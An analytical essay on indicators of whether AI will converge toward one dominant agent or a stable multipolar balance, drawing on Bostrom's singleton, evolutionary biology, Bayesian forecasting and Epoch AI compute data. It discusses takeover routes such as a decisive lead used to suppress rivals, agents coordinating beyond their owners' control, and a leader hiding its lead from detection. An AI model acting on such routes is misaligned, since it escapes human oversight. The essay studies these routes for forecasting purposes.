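# Observable Indicators of Convergence Toward One AI Agent or Stable Multipolarity

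## What does convergence toward one AI agent mean, and why do some expect it?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, uses software tools and acts with little supervision. In 2026, many companies and governments own such agents. Forecasters disagree about whether that will last. Some expect a unipolar outcome, in which one AI system, or one agency acting through AI, controls the future. Others expect a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their controllers hold comparable power. Multipolarity is stable if the balance persists because no party can eliminate, absorb or permanently outgrow the others. Consolidation is movement from many independent centres of AI power toward fewer, and convergence toward one agent is its extreme case.

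Three terms from the AI industry recur in this debate. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains some of the most capable models of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Bostrom's singleton

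The standard term for the unipolar end point is "singleton", which the philosopher Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other powers, that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach of Earth.

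The definition of a singleton is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and those agents could decide what the singleton does.

The world could converge toward one agent without conquest. In one route Bostrom describes, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to want fundamentally the same things, and so amount to one agency in his broad sense. In another, a moral code enforces itself by telling its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can detect who complies, everyone still outside does better by joining. If the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom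 counts the result as a singleton.

This breadth makes a singleton hard to see. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. The world could have a hundred AI companies and millions of agents with different goals, and still have a single agency at the top.

### Three things that could become one

Discussions of "one AI" conflate having a single organisation that controls AI, a single family of models in use, and a single agent that acts. Any one of these could happen without the other two.

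If a single holding company bought every frontier developer, it might keep all their model families because different customers prefer different ones. The agents running on those models would then go on bidding against each other on behalf of different clients.

If one open-weight model became so good and so cheap that everybody built on it, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would be copies of the same parameters. Only the model would have converged, because the two agents would still negotiate the price under opposite instructions and run on hardware owned by rival firms.

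Agents could unite without either of these. Bostrom's idea of a self-enforcing code applies easily to software agents. Agents from competing developers, running on quite different models, could adopt a common protocol and refuse to deal with any agent that does not follow it. Their owners would formally remain competitors, but if the protocol prescribed enough of the agents' behavior, the agents would act as a bloc that no owner directs.

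Agents have the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton only if they act as one. A sole owner has these powers if its agents obey it, and a sole model family might make it easier for agents to coordinate, but neither is a singleton by itself. A merger between two developers and growing similarity between their models are therefore evidence of different kinds of convergence.

### The long trend and the decisive lead

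Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thought this was more likely true than not and gave several reasons.

One reason to expect convergence is historical. People have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and institutions of international governance. If this trend toward larger groups continues, it ends with a single global one. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, reports a more detailed sequence from Yohay Carmel. It runs from forager bands to farming settlements in the Levant, to small cities such as Jericho, to Mesopotamian city-states, to kingdoms beginning with unified Egypt, to empires from Achaemenid Persia onward and, more tentatively, to a single global network.

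This argument depends entirely on the last step, from a few units to one, which has the least evidence behind it. Every earlier merger left other societies of comparable size standing, so the trend toward larger units does not establish that this step will follow. A global network that trades and communicates as one unit also lacks both of Bostrom's powers, since nobody at the top of it can levy taxes or redraw borders.

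Bostrom suggests that a world of many independent agencies may be unable to solve certain problems, such as arms races, and that support for a singleton could grow as those problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. He expected surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make a singleton easier to form, but thought cryptography might make a centrally controlled one harder to form.

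AI matters to this argument mainly because it could remove the limits that stopped earlier empires and companies from growing. Large human organisations are held back by members who pursue their own interests and by the slow exchange of information in words. An AI organisation could copy an agent it already trusts instead of hiring a stranger, and the copies could exchange data at machine speed. If the copies stay loyal to the whole after months of separate experience, these limits on size might disappear. Whether they would stay loyal is very uncertain, and we can't settle the question from the history of human institutions.

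According to the first-mover argument, convergence could follow from a single breakthrough, without a long trend. An agency makes a breakthrough in AI (Bostrom also considered molecular nanotechnology) that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to stop every rival from catching up. It uses that lead to hold rivals back, especially in the technologies its own security depends on. It then uses surveillance and other security technologies to suppress internal challengers. Bostrom thought the resulting order might be perpetually stable.

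Many versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. This would explain how a small lead could become an overwhelming one. Whether a lead of a few months would be enough depends on how fast self-improvement runs. A slower variant has no decisive moment. The leader has more to reinvest, so it grows faster than everyone else and eventually becomes far larger than they are.

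### What biologists require of a new individual

The third argument comes from evolution. Several times in the history of life, independent units became parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole, which biologists call a transition in individuality. Two ancient microbes merged into the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell type of animals and plants. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and solitary insects to colonies. On this view, AI agents that now act separately could be the next units to combine into a larger one.

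Biologists call something a new individual only if its parts share a reproductive fate. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, once the transition to a new individual is complete, the original units can replicate only as part of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on them. For example, a liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through an egg or a sperm.

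The parts must also divide the labour, and the extent of the division indicates how far the process has gone. *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea, 2023) compares a mammal, which has hundreds of cell types, with a sponge that has six. Reproduction is the most important task to specialise, because a colony that starts a new colony from a large sample of its members will probably include some defective ones. A small set of dedicated reproducers usually avoids this. Corals have no reproductive specialists and essentially no other division of labour, while bryozoans, also colonial marine animals, have reproductive specialists and separate types for feeding and defence.

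Finally, something must keep conflict among the parts in check. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that no transition can proceed stably otherwise, citing insect colonies, where a key conflict is over who replaces the founding queen. Cancer is a failure of this control. In Tasmanian devils, tumour cells have escaped their original host and now pass from animal to animal as a separate lineage.

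Cooperation alone is far from sufficient for a transition. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that many cooperative groups are not on the way to one.

The biological analogy applies fairly directly to software. In an early version of the argument, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argued that evolutionary pressures on software copies of human brains would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. With present-day AI, the equivalent would be a large system containing specialised subagents, much as a body contains neurons and blood cells. The subagents would hold no resources of their own, and could neither set their own objectives nor control their own updates. Alignment training, which developers use to make models pursue intended goals,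 would serve the same function as the body's defences against cancer.

Taken at face value, the biological analogy supports a future of fewer and larger units, but it gives no reason to expect only one. Each of these transitions produced a population of cells, organisms or colonies that competed with one another. Selection can act on these larger units only if there are several that differ and reproduce. Shulman, too, writes of superorganisms in the plural.

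### What Rainey and Hochberg claim

Rainey and Hochberg, the biologists who have applied this theory to AI most directly, do not predict a single AI either. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that people and AI could together form an integrated individual, with selection acting on the combination. Their model is the eukaryotic cell: humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would serve as the informational centre. In a passage quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they describe AI "not as a separate agent, but as a core architectural element" of the collective.

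They think early signs are already visible. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists AI's influence on partner choice and careers, the loop in which people train AI that then shapes people, and a growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These are evidence of dependence, but not of the joint reproduction that the theory requires.

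Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, responds to that demand by distinguishing three routes. In the first, a persistent AI system, central or distributed, coordinates human affairs without reproducing. In the second, AI lineages replicate and evolve independently, then form partnerships with humans, as microbes have done with each other. In the third, parents pass AI on to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already described how this third route might work. An algorithm would be copied from the parents' devices to the child's device, so the human–AI pair would have descendants. He regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for a new individual.

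Firms compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests they could if their routines, knowledge and decision structures were encoded in a portable AI system. Someone could then copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a descendant firm. Schönfeldt discusses the same possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*.

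The route that looks most like a singleton is a central system that persists without reproducing, which Rainey places largely outside full Darwinian individuality. The other two routes would produce many human–AI composites. So neither work is evidence for convergence on one AI.

Rainey does warn that humans could end up like mitochondria, however many composites there are. One of the two microbes behind the eukaryotic cell gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, has lost most of its genome and is controlled by the nucleus. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition ends up in control. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) raises the separate difficulty that a composite that counted as an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to count as a cognitive one. An "agent"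 in the AI debate has goals and acts on them, which a composite might not do even if its parts reproduced together.

### McShea's doubts, and how far they reach

McShea doubts that human societies have gone far down this road even without AI. He gives four reasons.

1. **Overconnection.** An individual must first be a distinct entity, with strong connections inside and weaker ones outside. People belong to families, employers, clubs and nations whose boundaries cut across each other, which blurs all of them.
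2. **Weak selection.** Entities can succeed by persisting, by growing or by reproducing, and only reproduction tests many variants in parallel and so builds complex adaptations. Human societies mostly persist and grow. Few of them have daughter societies.
3. **Reversible roles.** A liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. The occasional fireman becomes a piano player.
4. **No complexity drain.** When a larger whole takes over, its parts lose parts of their own, as mitochondria lost genes. Human anatomy has suffered no comparable loss, and people can still survive alone in the wild.

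McShea acknowledges that much of this is impressionistic, and he takes no strong stand on whether societies are individuals. They may have become individuals in a different way, in which case his reasons might not apply. Nejad Kourki is firmer. He considers weak selection the most serious of the four objections, because selection can act on societies as wholes only if they are autonomous reproducers, and heavy dependence among a society's members does not make it one.

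These objections concern people, and some are weaker when the parts are software. An operator can copy an agent thousands of times, fix its role permanently and remove whatever the role doesn't need, which would be a deliberate complexity drain. Overconnection may even favour unity. McShea's example is a fungus whose internal cell walls have broken down, so that it is no longer multicellular but is a single cavity. AI systems that shared everything might merge in a similar way, without going through anything a biologist would recognise as a transition.

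Weak selection, by contrast, applies more strongly to a singleton than to any human society. A lone world agency has no competitors of its own kind and no offspring. It can only persist and grow, so selection would do little to build or repair its internal organisation. Designers, or the agency itself, would have to do that. The evolutionary argument is therefore a poor substitute for an account of who would design such a system and how it would stay coherent.

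### The case for many

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, start from the same evolutionary transitions but forecast the opposite. They hold that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than a better individual brain. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy that the accounts made possible. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and even more AI agents in shifting combinations, and to resemble the growth of a city.

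Their most concrete evidence is earlier work in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced internal debates between distinct perspectives that questioned and corrected one another. They attribute the models' higher accuracy on hard reasoning tasks to these debates, and say they demonstrated the causal link by priming and amplifying the conversation. This hardly counts against a singleton, because the debate takes place within one model under one operator, and Bostrom's definition allows any amount of internal variety. Their historical argument is ambiguous too, since a "socially aggregated" unit of cognition is also a larger unit.

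Competition is a stronger reason to expect many AIs. In a close race, several developers reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, and the leader can beat any single follower but not all of them together. Because the followers can foresee being beaten one at a time, they have a strong reason to unite against the leader while they still can, as states and players of strategy games do. New alliances can then contain the next contender. If returns to size also diminish at some point, the leader's growth slows and the balance can last.

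Ecology also gives reason to doubt that one AI agent would take over. Intense competition has not filled the Earth with a single species, because how well a strategy works depends on what everyone else is doing. A very successful predator thins out its prey and drives the survivors to evolve defences, which creates openings for others. Position also matters, so an AI could understand perfectly how a president or an incumbent firm came to power and still be unable to take their place.

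General intelligence is the weak point in the forecast of many AIs. If greater intelligence were an advantage in every niche, whatever competitors did, the smartest system could copy or improve on any rival's strategy, and variety would survive only as specialists within that system. This is a very strong condition, because extra intelligence would have to keep providing a net benefit without limit, and general ability would have to beat specialised ability everywhere. Humans came close to such dominance over other animals without being faster or stronger. Nobody knows whether a gap between two advanced AI systems would have the same effect as the gap between humans and tigers, so the forecast deserves only moderate confidence.

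"Many" also covers a range of worlds between two quite different extremes, an oligopoly and a fully diluted population. In an oligopoly, a handful of AIs of roughly comparable strength watch each other and form coalitions, and game theory is the natural way to analyse them. A fully diluted population has so many AIs that no single one matters much. They might form an orderly market society, or they might copy themselves until energy and hardware run out and then face harsh selection. Economics and evolutionary biology are better suited to analysing this case.

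An oligopoly of AIs could become a singleton without any of its members being eliminated. A few AIs locked in a damaging stalemate could agree to divide resources in proportion to their strength. They would count as one agency under Bostrom's definition if the agreement were self-enforcing and covered the whole world.

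## What would count as evidence for or against convergence?

An observation helps to decide between two forecasts only if it is more probable under one than the other. Growth in total AI spending does not help, because spending would rise about as fast whether the world were heading toward a single dominant system or several rivals were staying level. A forecaster who learns that spending has doubled should therefore not change her view of which outcome is more likely. Richards Heuer built a method for CIA analysts on this idea. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he tells them to write the rival hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then examine each item's "diagnosticity", meaning how well it separates the hypotheses.

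### Weighing a single signal

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

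The prior odds are those before the observation, and the posterior odds are those after it.

Suppose a forecaster gives convergence toward one agent a probability of 25% and stable multipolarity 75% (the figures in this example are invented). She learns that the largest developer's share of compute rose this year. She thinks such a rise has a probability of 60% if the world is converging and 40% if the balance is stable, so the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Her odds of convergence rise from 1:3 to 1.5:3, which raises her probability from 25% to 33%.

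Now suppose that the leader instead widens its capability lead for three years in a row, although its closest rivals spend as much as it does. She gives this a probability of 0.3 under convergence and 0.05 under a stable balance. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 3, and her probability of convergence rises from 25% to 67%. She thinks a widening lead is less likely than a rising share of compute even if the world is converging, but it is far stronger evidence because a stable balance would so rarely produce it.

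Anyone who would raise their probability of convergence on seeing a signal must lower it if the signal doesn't appear. If the compute share fails to rise, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6 and her probability of convergence falls to 18%. If the lead fails to widen, the ratio is 0.7/0.95 and the probability falls to 20%. Her figures imply only an 11% chance that the lead widens, so she will usually be making the small downward revision.

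The inputs are the weak part of this calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), people who disagree about a hypothesis can still agree on how strongly it predicts the data if, for example, they know how often such events occur when it is true. A doctor knows how often a test detects a disease because many patients have taken it. There is no record of past transitions to advanced AI, so 0.6 and 0.4 are judgements, and forecasters may disagree about them as much as about the prior. A ratio estimated at 1.5 could easily be 1, which would make the evidence uninformative, while a ratio estimated at 6 would still favour the same hypothesis after a good deal of error.

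### Signals that share a cause

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends this form for grasping how strong a piece of evidence is. On this scale, between four and five signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 equal one signal with a ratio of 6. This makes it tempting to collect weak signals until they add up to a strong case.

Five signs of convergence could appear in the same year: the largest developer's share of compute rises, its share of revenue rises, its lead over the second-placed developer grows, a rival stops releasing open-weight models, and two small developers merge. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a forecaster treats them as independent, she multiplies the five ratios to get 7.6, which raises her probability of convergence from 25% to about 72%.

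But a shortage of advanced chips could have caused all five signals. The richest buyer is best able to get chips during a shortage, so its share of compute rises. It wins customers its rivals cannot serve and trains better models while they wait for hardware. Fewer developers can afford to give models away, and weak ones merge to survive. Anyone who knew about the shortage would have expected all five signals under either forecast. In that case, the five together justify little more than the 33% justified by one. If the four later signals each contributed a ratio of 1.02, she would end at 35%.

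Analysts can avoid double-counting overlapping signals by asking how probable each new signal is given both the hypothesis and the signals already counted. A rise in revenue share might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 by itself, but a ratio close to 1 once the analyst has counted a rise in compute share.

Signals that usually move together are most informative when they diverge. If compute becomes more concentrated but followers still keep pace with the leader, the extra compute is not producing a durable lead. That is some evidence against forecasts of a decisive lead.

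### Level, trend and stability

"AI is concentrated" can mean that the players are unequal now (the level), that they are becoming more unequal (the trend), or that their relative positions last (the stability). Convergence is a claim about the trend, so a high level of concentration alone is not evidence for it.

The usual measure of the level of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% have an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The effective number of firms is one divided by the HHI computed on fractional shares. In this example it is 1/0.30, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal firms.

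| Shares (%) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 7,300 | 1.4 |

When one firm has an 85% share, the effective number is close to one even if three competitors are still in business. But an HHI of 3,000 can describe a market where the leader is a third larger than its nearest rival or one where it is five times as large. That difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about a decisive lead, so the leader's share should be reported alongside the index.

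*The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) treats concentration among states as depending on both the number of major powers and the inequality among them. The HHI can be split the same way. Four firms with equal shares have an HHI of 2,500. Inequality adds 500 if the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and 4,800 if one firm has 85% and the other three have 5% each. Mansfield also found that wars seem to be most frequent at intermediate levels of concentration. AI developers are not states, but this result is a reason not to assume that each increase in concentration has the same effect on the balance among them.

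To find the trend in concentration, one measures its level repeatedly and compares the results. IFs, a long-range forecasting model from the University of Denver, has separate terms for the concentration of power among the great powers and the change in that concentration.

Stability needs a separate definition. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964), as reproduced in the reading notes *Deutsch and Singer Multiple Power* (2008), defines it as the probability that the system keeps its essential characteristics, that no nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war breaks out. Stable multipolarity in the AI debate is a weaker condition, which a balance of power could meet even with a great deal of conflict.

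The HHI can miss instability completely. If the firms with 40% and 30% swap places in a year, the index stays at 3,000. Williams's *Commitment Problems* sets out a measure for pairs of states that registers the swap. It divides the ratio of their capabilities in one year by the ratio in the next, inverts the result if it exceeds 1, and subtracts it from 1. Zero means relative power has not changed, and values near 1 mean it has changed a lot. For this swap, the measure is 0.44. It doesn't show the direction of change, so it gives the same number whether a leader doubles its advantage or loses half of it.

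A concentrated but steady oligopoly is evidence for stable multipolarity, since the largest firm has had time to absorb or outgrow the others and hasn't done so. Frequent changes of leader are also evidence for it, because each leader lost its advantage before it could use it to shut the others out. Rising concentration is evidence against stable multipolarity when the same firm leads each year and its lead grows.

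### What the three forecasts predict

Convergence could come through a decisive lead or through a slow evolutionary merger, considered here in its extreme form, where everything merges into a single composite. The entries below are inferred from each mechanism, and supporters of any of the three views might dispute some of them.

| Signal | Decisive lead | Slow evolutionary merger | Stable balance | Where the predictions coincide |
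|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of compute and revenue | High, then one holder's share climbs steeply | Owners may stay numerous while their systems grow dependent on each other | High or moderate, with no holder gaining for long | All three are compatible with a high level |
| Gap between leader and followers | Can be small until AI does most AI research, then widens without catch-up | Little bearing | Stays within bounds; the leader may change | All three are compatible with a small gap today |
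| Spread of open-weight models | Widely used, but further and further behind | Widely used, with most systems built on a few shared models | Widely used and close enough to the best to replace them | All three are compatible with wide use |
| Merging and similarity of models | Rivals imitate the leader until it pulls away | Similarity grows, then parts lose the ability to run separately | Similarity grows through copying, but the models remain separable | All three predict growing similarity |
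| Coordination of AI agents | Close among the leader's own agents; rivals form defensive blocs | Close across owners and hard to reverse | Trade, common standards and shifting alliances | All three predict more coordination |

Most of what makes the news belongs in the last column. An announcement that models are growing more alike, or that agents from different companies now work together, has a ratio close to 1 without the details in the middle columns. We need to know whether similar models could still work alone, which is close to the test biologists use to identify a new individual, and whether agents that coordinate can leave the arrangement.

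Coordination among rivals can count against convergence on one agent. For example, followers might ally against a leader. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes another case, in which projects pool their technical insights and so advance faster than anyone outside the pool. But rivals that merged their goals to avoid conflict would in practice be one agent. In a reply to a reader, Hoffman concedes that the line between a cooperative multipolar world and a singleton is blurry, and that this is a major weakness of his attempt to divide the possibilities cleanly.

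Hoffman's most useful indicator, which the table's headings omit, is what developers do with their advances. If they earn most by selling each improvement as soon as it is ready, anyone with capital can copy the leader's success, which favours multipolarity. If projects keep their best improvements to themselves, the leader could at some point stop maximising income and devote all of its AI's work to improving the AI, which would favour a singleton. A leader withdrawing its best system from paying customers, for reasons other than safety or cost, would be fairly strong evidence of this. Secrecy alone would be weaker evidence, because rented access and leaks could still keep rivals close.

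How followers catch up also matters. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives several reasons why even a decisive technological lead may be temporary, including espionage, independent discovery and the near-simultaneous arrival of several developers. A short lag that comes from independent discovery is better evidence of a lasting balance than an equally short lag that comes from espionage, because better security can end espionage but doesn't prevent independent discovery.

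Convergence can happen through a decisive lead or a slow merger, so the probability of a signal under convergence is a weighted average over the two routes. Suppose a widening lead has a probability of 0.5 under a decisive lead and 0.1 under either a slow merger or a stable balance. A forecaster who gives convergence a 25% probability, split evenly between the two routes, should use 0.3 for convergence as a whole. The likelihood ratio of convergence to a stable balance is then 3, rather than the 5 she would get by considering only a decisive lead. The same signal can support convergence and count against one of its routes. Seeing a widening lead raises the probability of convergence to 50% and that of a decisive lead from 12.5% to about 42%, but it lowers that of a slow merger from 12.5% to about 8%.

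### Putting dates on "eventually"

Bostrom hypothesizes that a singleton will "eventually" form but gives no date, so present data cannot count against his hypothesis. Even if the world had fifty equally strong AI developers in 2040, a singleton might still form in 2400.

Clearer wording would not fully solve the problem, because in Hoffman's account a multipolar world can become a singleton at any time, but a singleton is permanent once established. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) also allows for a later singleton within its multipolar scenario, after changes in the balance of power or a shock such as terrorism. So no number of multipolar years would rule out eventual convergence. Nor could they confirm that multipolarity is stable, since that claim covers the whole future, though the emergence of a singleton would refute it.

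A forecast that a singleton will "eventually" form is easier to test if it includes a yearly rate. Suppose that, if a singleton is coming, it has a 5% chance of forming in each year that it has not yet formed. The probability of ten years without one is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60, compared with 1 under stable multipolarity. A forecaster who initially thought a singleton was 25% likely should lower her estimate to 17% after those ten years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, she should lower it only to 24.8%. "Eventually" is compatible with both rates and with far slower ones.

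Calendar deadlines are often unsuitable for testing predictions of a decisive lead, because supporters tie those predictions to an event. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as finding it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports Bostrom's time ranges for the step from human-level to superintelligent AI: minutes to days if it is fast, months to years if moderate, and decades to centuries if slow. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines whether one state could use superintelligence to overpower another, argues that a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

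A testable version would therefore measure time from the event. For example, the forecast could be that the leader's advantage over the second-placed developer will at least triple within two years of AI systems doing most AI research unaided. Forecasts should use quantities on which the outcome depends. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, proposes a model in which those are the second AI's lag behind the first and the times each side needs to prepare an attack or a defence. A forecast of a slow merger could instead specify a rate, such as the share of commercial agents each year that cannot operate apart from one common system. A forecast of a stable balance could be that no developer will hold more than half of frontier compute for three consecutive years before 2040. These thresholds are examples, but supporters of each forecast should attach a probability to them in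 advance.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, did this exercise for another distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential-risk experts, about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions with dates and thresholds. For instance, "power-seeking behaviour" became a question about whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI that had done things such as hacking or acquiring significant resources, at a cost of more than $5 million. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms.

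Even so, the most informative question in the comparison, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffectual response, was expected to resolve only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A question about revenue from deep learning by 2030 was expected to resolve under 2%. This is weak evidence about convergence, because it concerns a different outcome and comes from eight people making unusually difficult estimates, some of them in under a minute. Still, it would be surprising if a single market-share figure resolved much more of the uncertainty about convergence, which is an equally remote question.

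Opposing camps may also need different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics said they would respond to real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, while the concerned group ranked questions about alignment research highest. A question with a deadline could still bring the concerned group closer to the sceptics, because they would be less worried if the deadline passed without the dangerous capabilities appearing.

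### Early and late signals

Early signals, such as a rising share of compute or a developer keeping its advances to itself, appear while several parties can still change course. Their likelihood ratios are modest because many stable multipolar worlds produce them too. Late signals appear when the outcome is close. If one agency could shut down its rivals' data centres at will and nobody could retaliate, the ratio would be enormous, since this comes near to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but by then the forecaster could do little with the information.

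Hoffman points out that other projects can suppress a would-be singleton only if they detect it early enough to act. A leader that knows this has a reason to hide. Hoffman also notes that suppressing one path may make a slower but less detectable path the fastest one left.

The absence of a visible lead is weaker evidence against convergence if developers can hide one. In the earlier example, a forecaster who saw no widening lead lowered her probability of convergence from 25% to 20%. If a leader on its way to dominance would hide its lead half the time, the probability of seeing the signal under convergence falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and seeing nothing lowers her estimate only to 23%. The absence of a signal is therefore more informative when the signal is hard to hide, such as the construction of very large data centres, than when a developer can withhold it, such as the ability of its best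 unreleased model.

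## How concentrated is the computing power behind leading AI?

Computing power is one of the better indicators to watch from outside because large data centres are hard to hide, although the margins of error are still wide. One gigawatt of AI data centre capacity requires about $38 billion of upfront investment, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Analysts can follow the construction by satellite. Epoch AI also publishes separate estimates of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them.

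The developers that use the most AI chips often own almost none of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories get only some of them. Developers can train the next model without owning the chips they use, but the owners could refuse to supply the hardware.

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of one Nvidia chip rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Rated speed leaves out memory and software, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models and less accurate for running them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a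 year when its rated computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These five American companies are hyperscalers, meaning very large data-centre operators. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Meta had about a tenth of the total.

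A rising joint share means that the five companies own more of the chips, but it doesn't show whether one of them is growing faster than the others. The published figures put bounds on the HHI, the sum of squared market shares. Google's 25% contributes 625 points and Meta's 10% contributes 100. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together hold another 36%, which adds 432 points if their shares are equal and 746 if one is as large as Google and another has nothing. The five therefore contribute between about 1,160 and 1,470 points, and the smaller owners probably add little. That is about as concentrated as a market of seven to nine owners with equal shares.

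Concentration is much higher one step up the supply chain, among chip designers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by the end of 2025. That share alone adds more than 4,300 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the effective number of chip designers was below 2.3. But Nvidia sells to rival developers, so its position is a shared dependency rather than a lead for any one of them. Google's alternative, the TPU, is also growing fast. Its supplier, Broadcom, doubled shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

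Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was less than any single American hyperscaler owned, and their share had been falling. The figure leaves out chips smuggled into China despite US export controls and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One sign of the smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. But an outside estimate that Epoch cites puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at a little over 100,000, none of them faster than an H100. Since 5% of the world total was equivalent to about a million H100s, those chips would add at most about half a percentage point to the Chinese share. It is harder to put an upper limit on the computing power rented abroad, which could add more.

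### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing power used by five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. The figures include research, training and inference (running finished models). The table combines its estimates for the end of 2025 with those for the end of 2024 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Each developer's share is a share of the five-company total.

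| Developer | End of 2024, thousand H100e (share) | End of 2025, thousand H100e (share) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (26%) | 1,743 (28%) | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (29%) | 1,583 (26%) | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 209 (14%) | 1,190 (19%) | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (17%) | 996 (16%) | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (14%) | 615 (10%) | 551–700 |

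Squaring and adding the shares gives an HHI of about 2,220 for the end of 2025, or an effective number of 4.5 developers. Five developers with equal shares would have an HHI of 2,000, so the differences in share add only about 220 points. A year earlier, the HHI was about 2,190 and the effective number was 4.6. The largest median was 1.1 times the second largest in both years, although the two developers had switched places.

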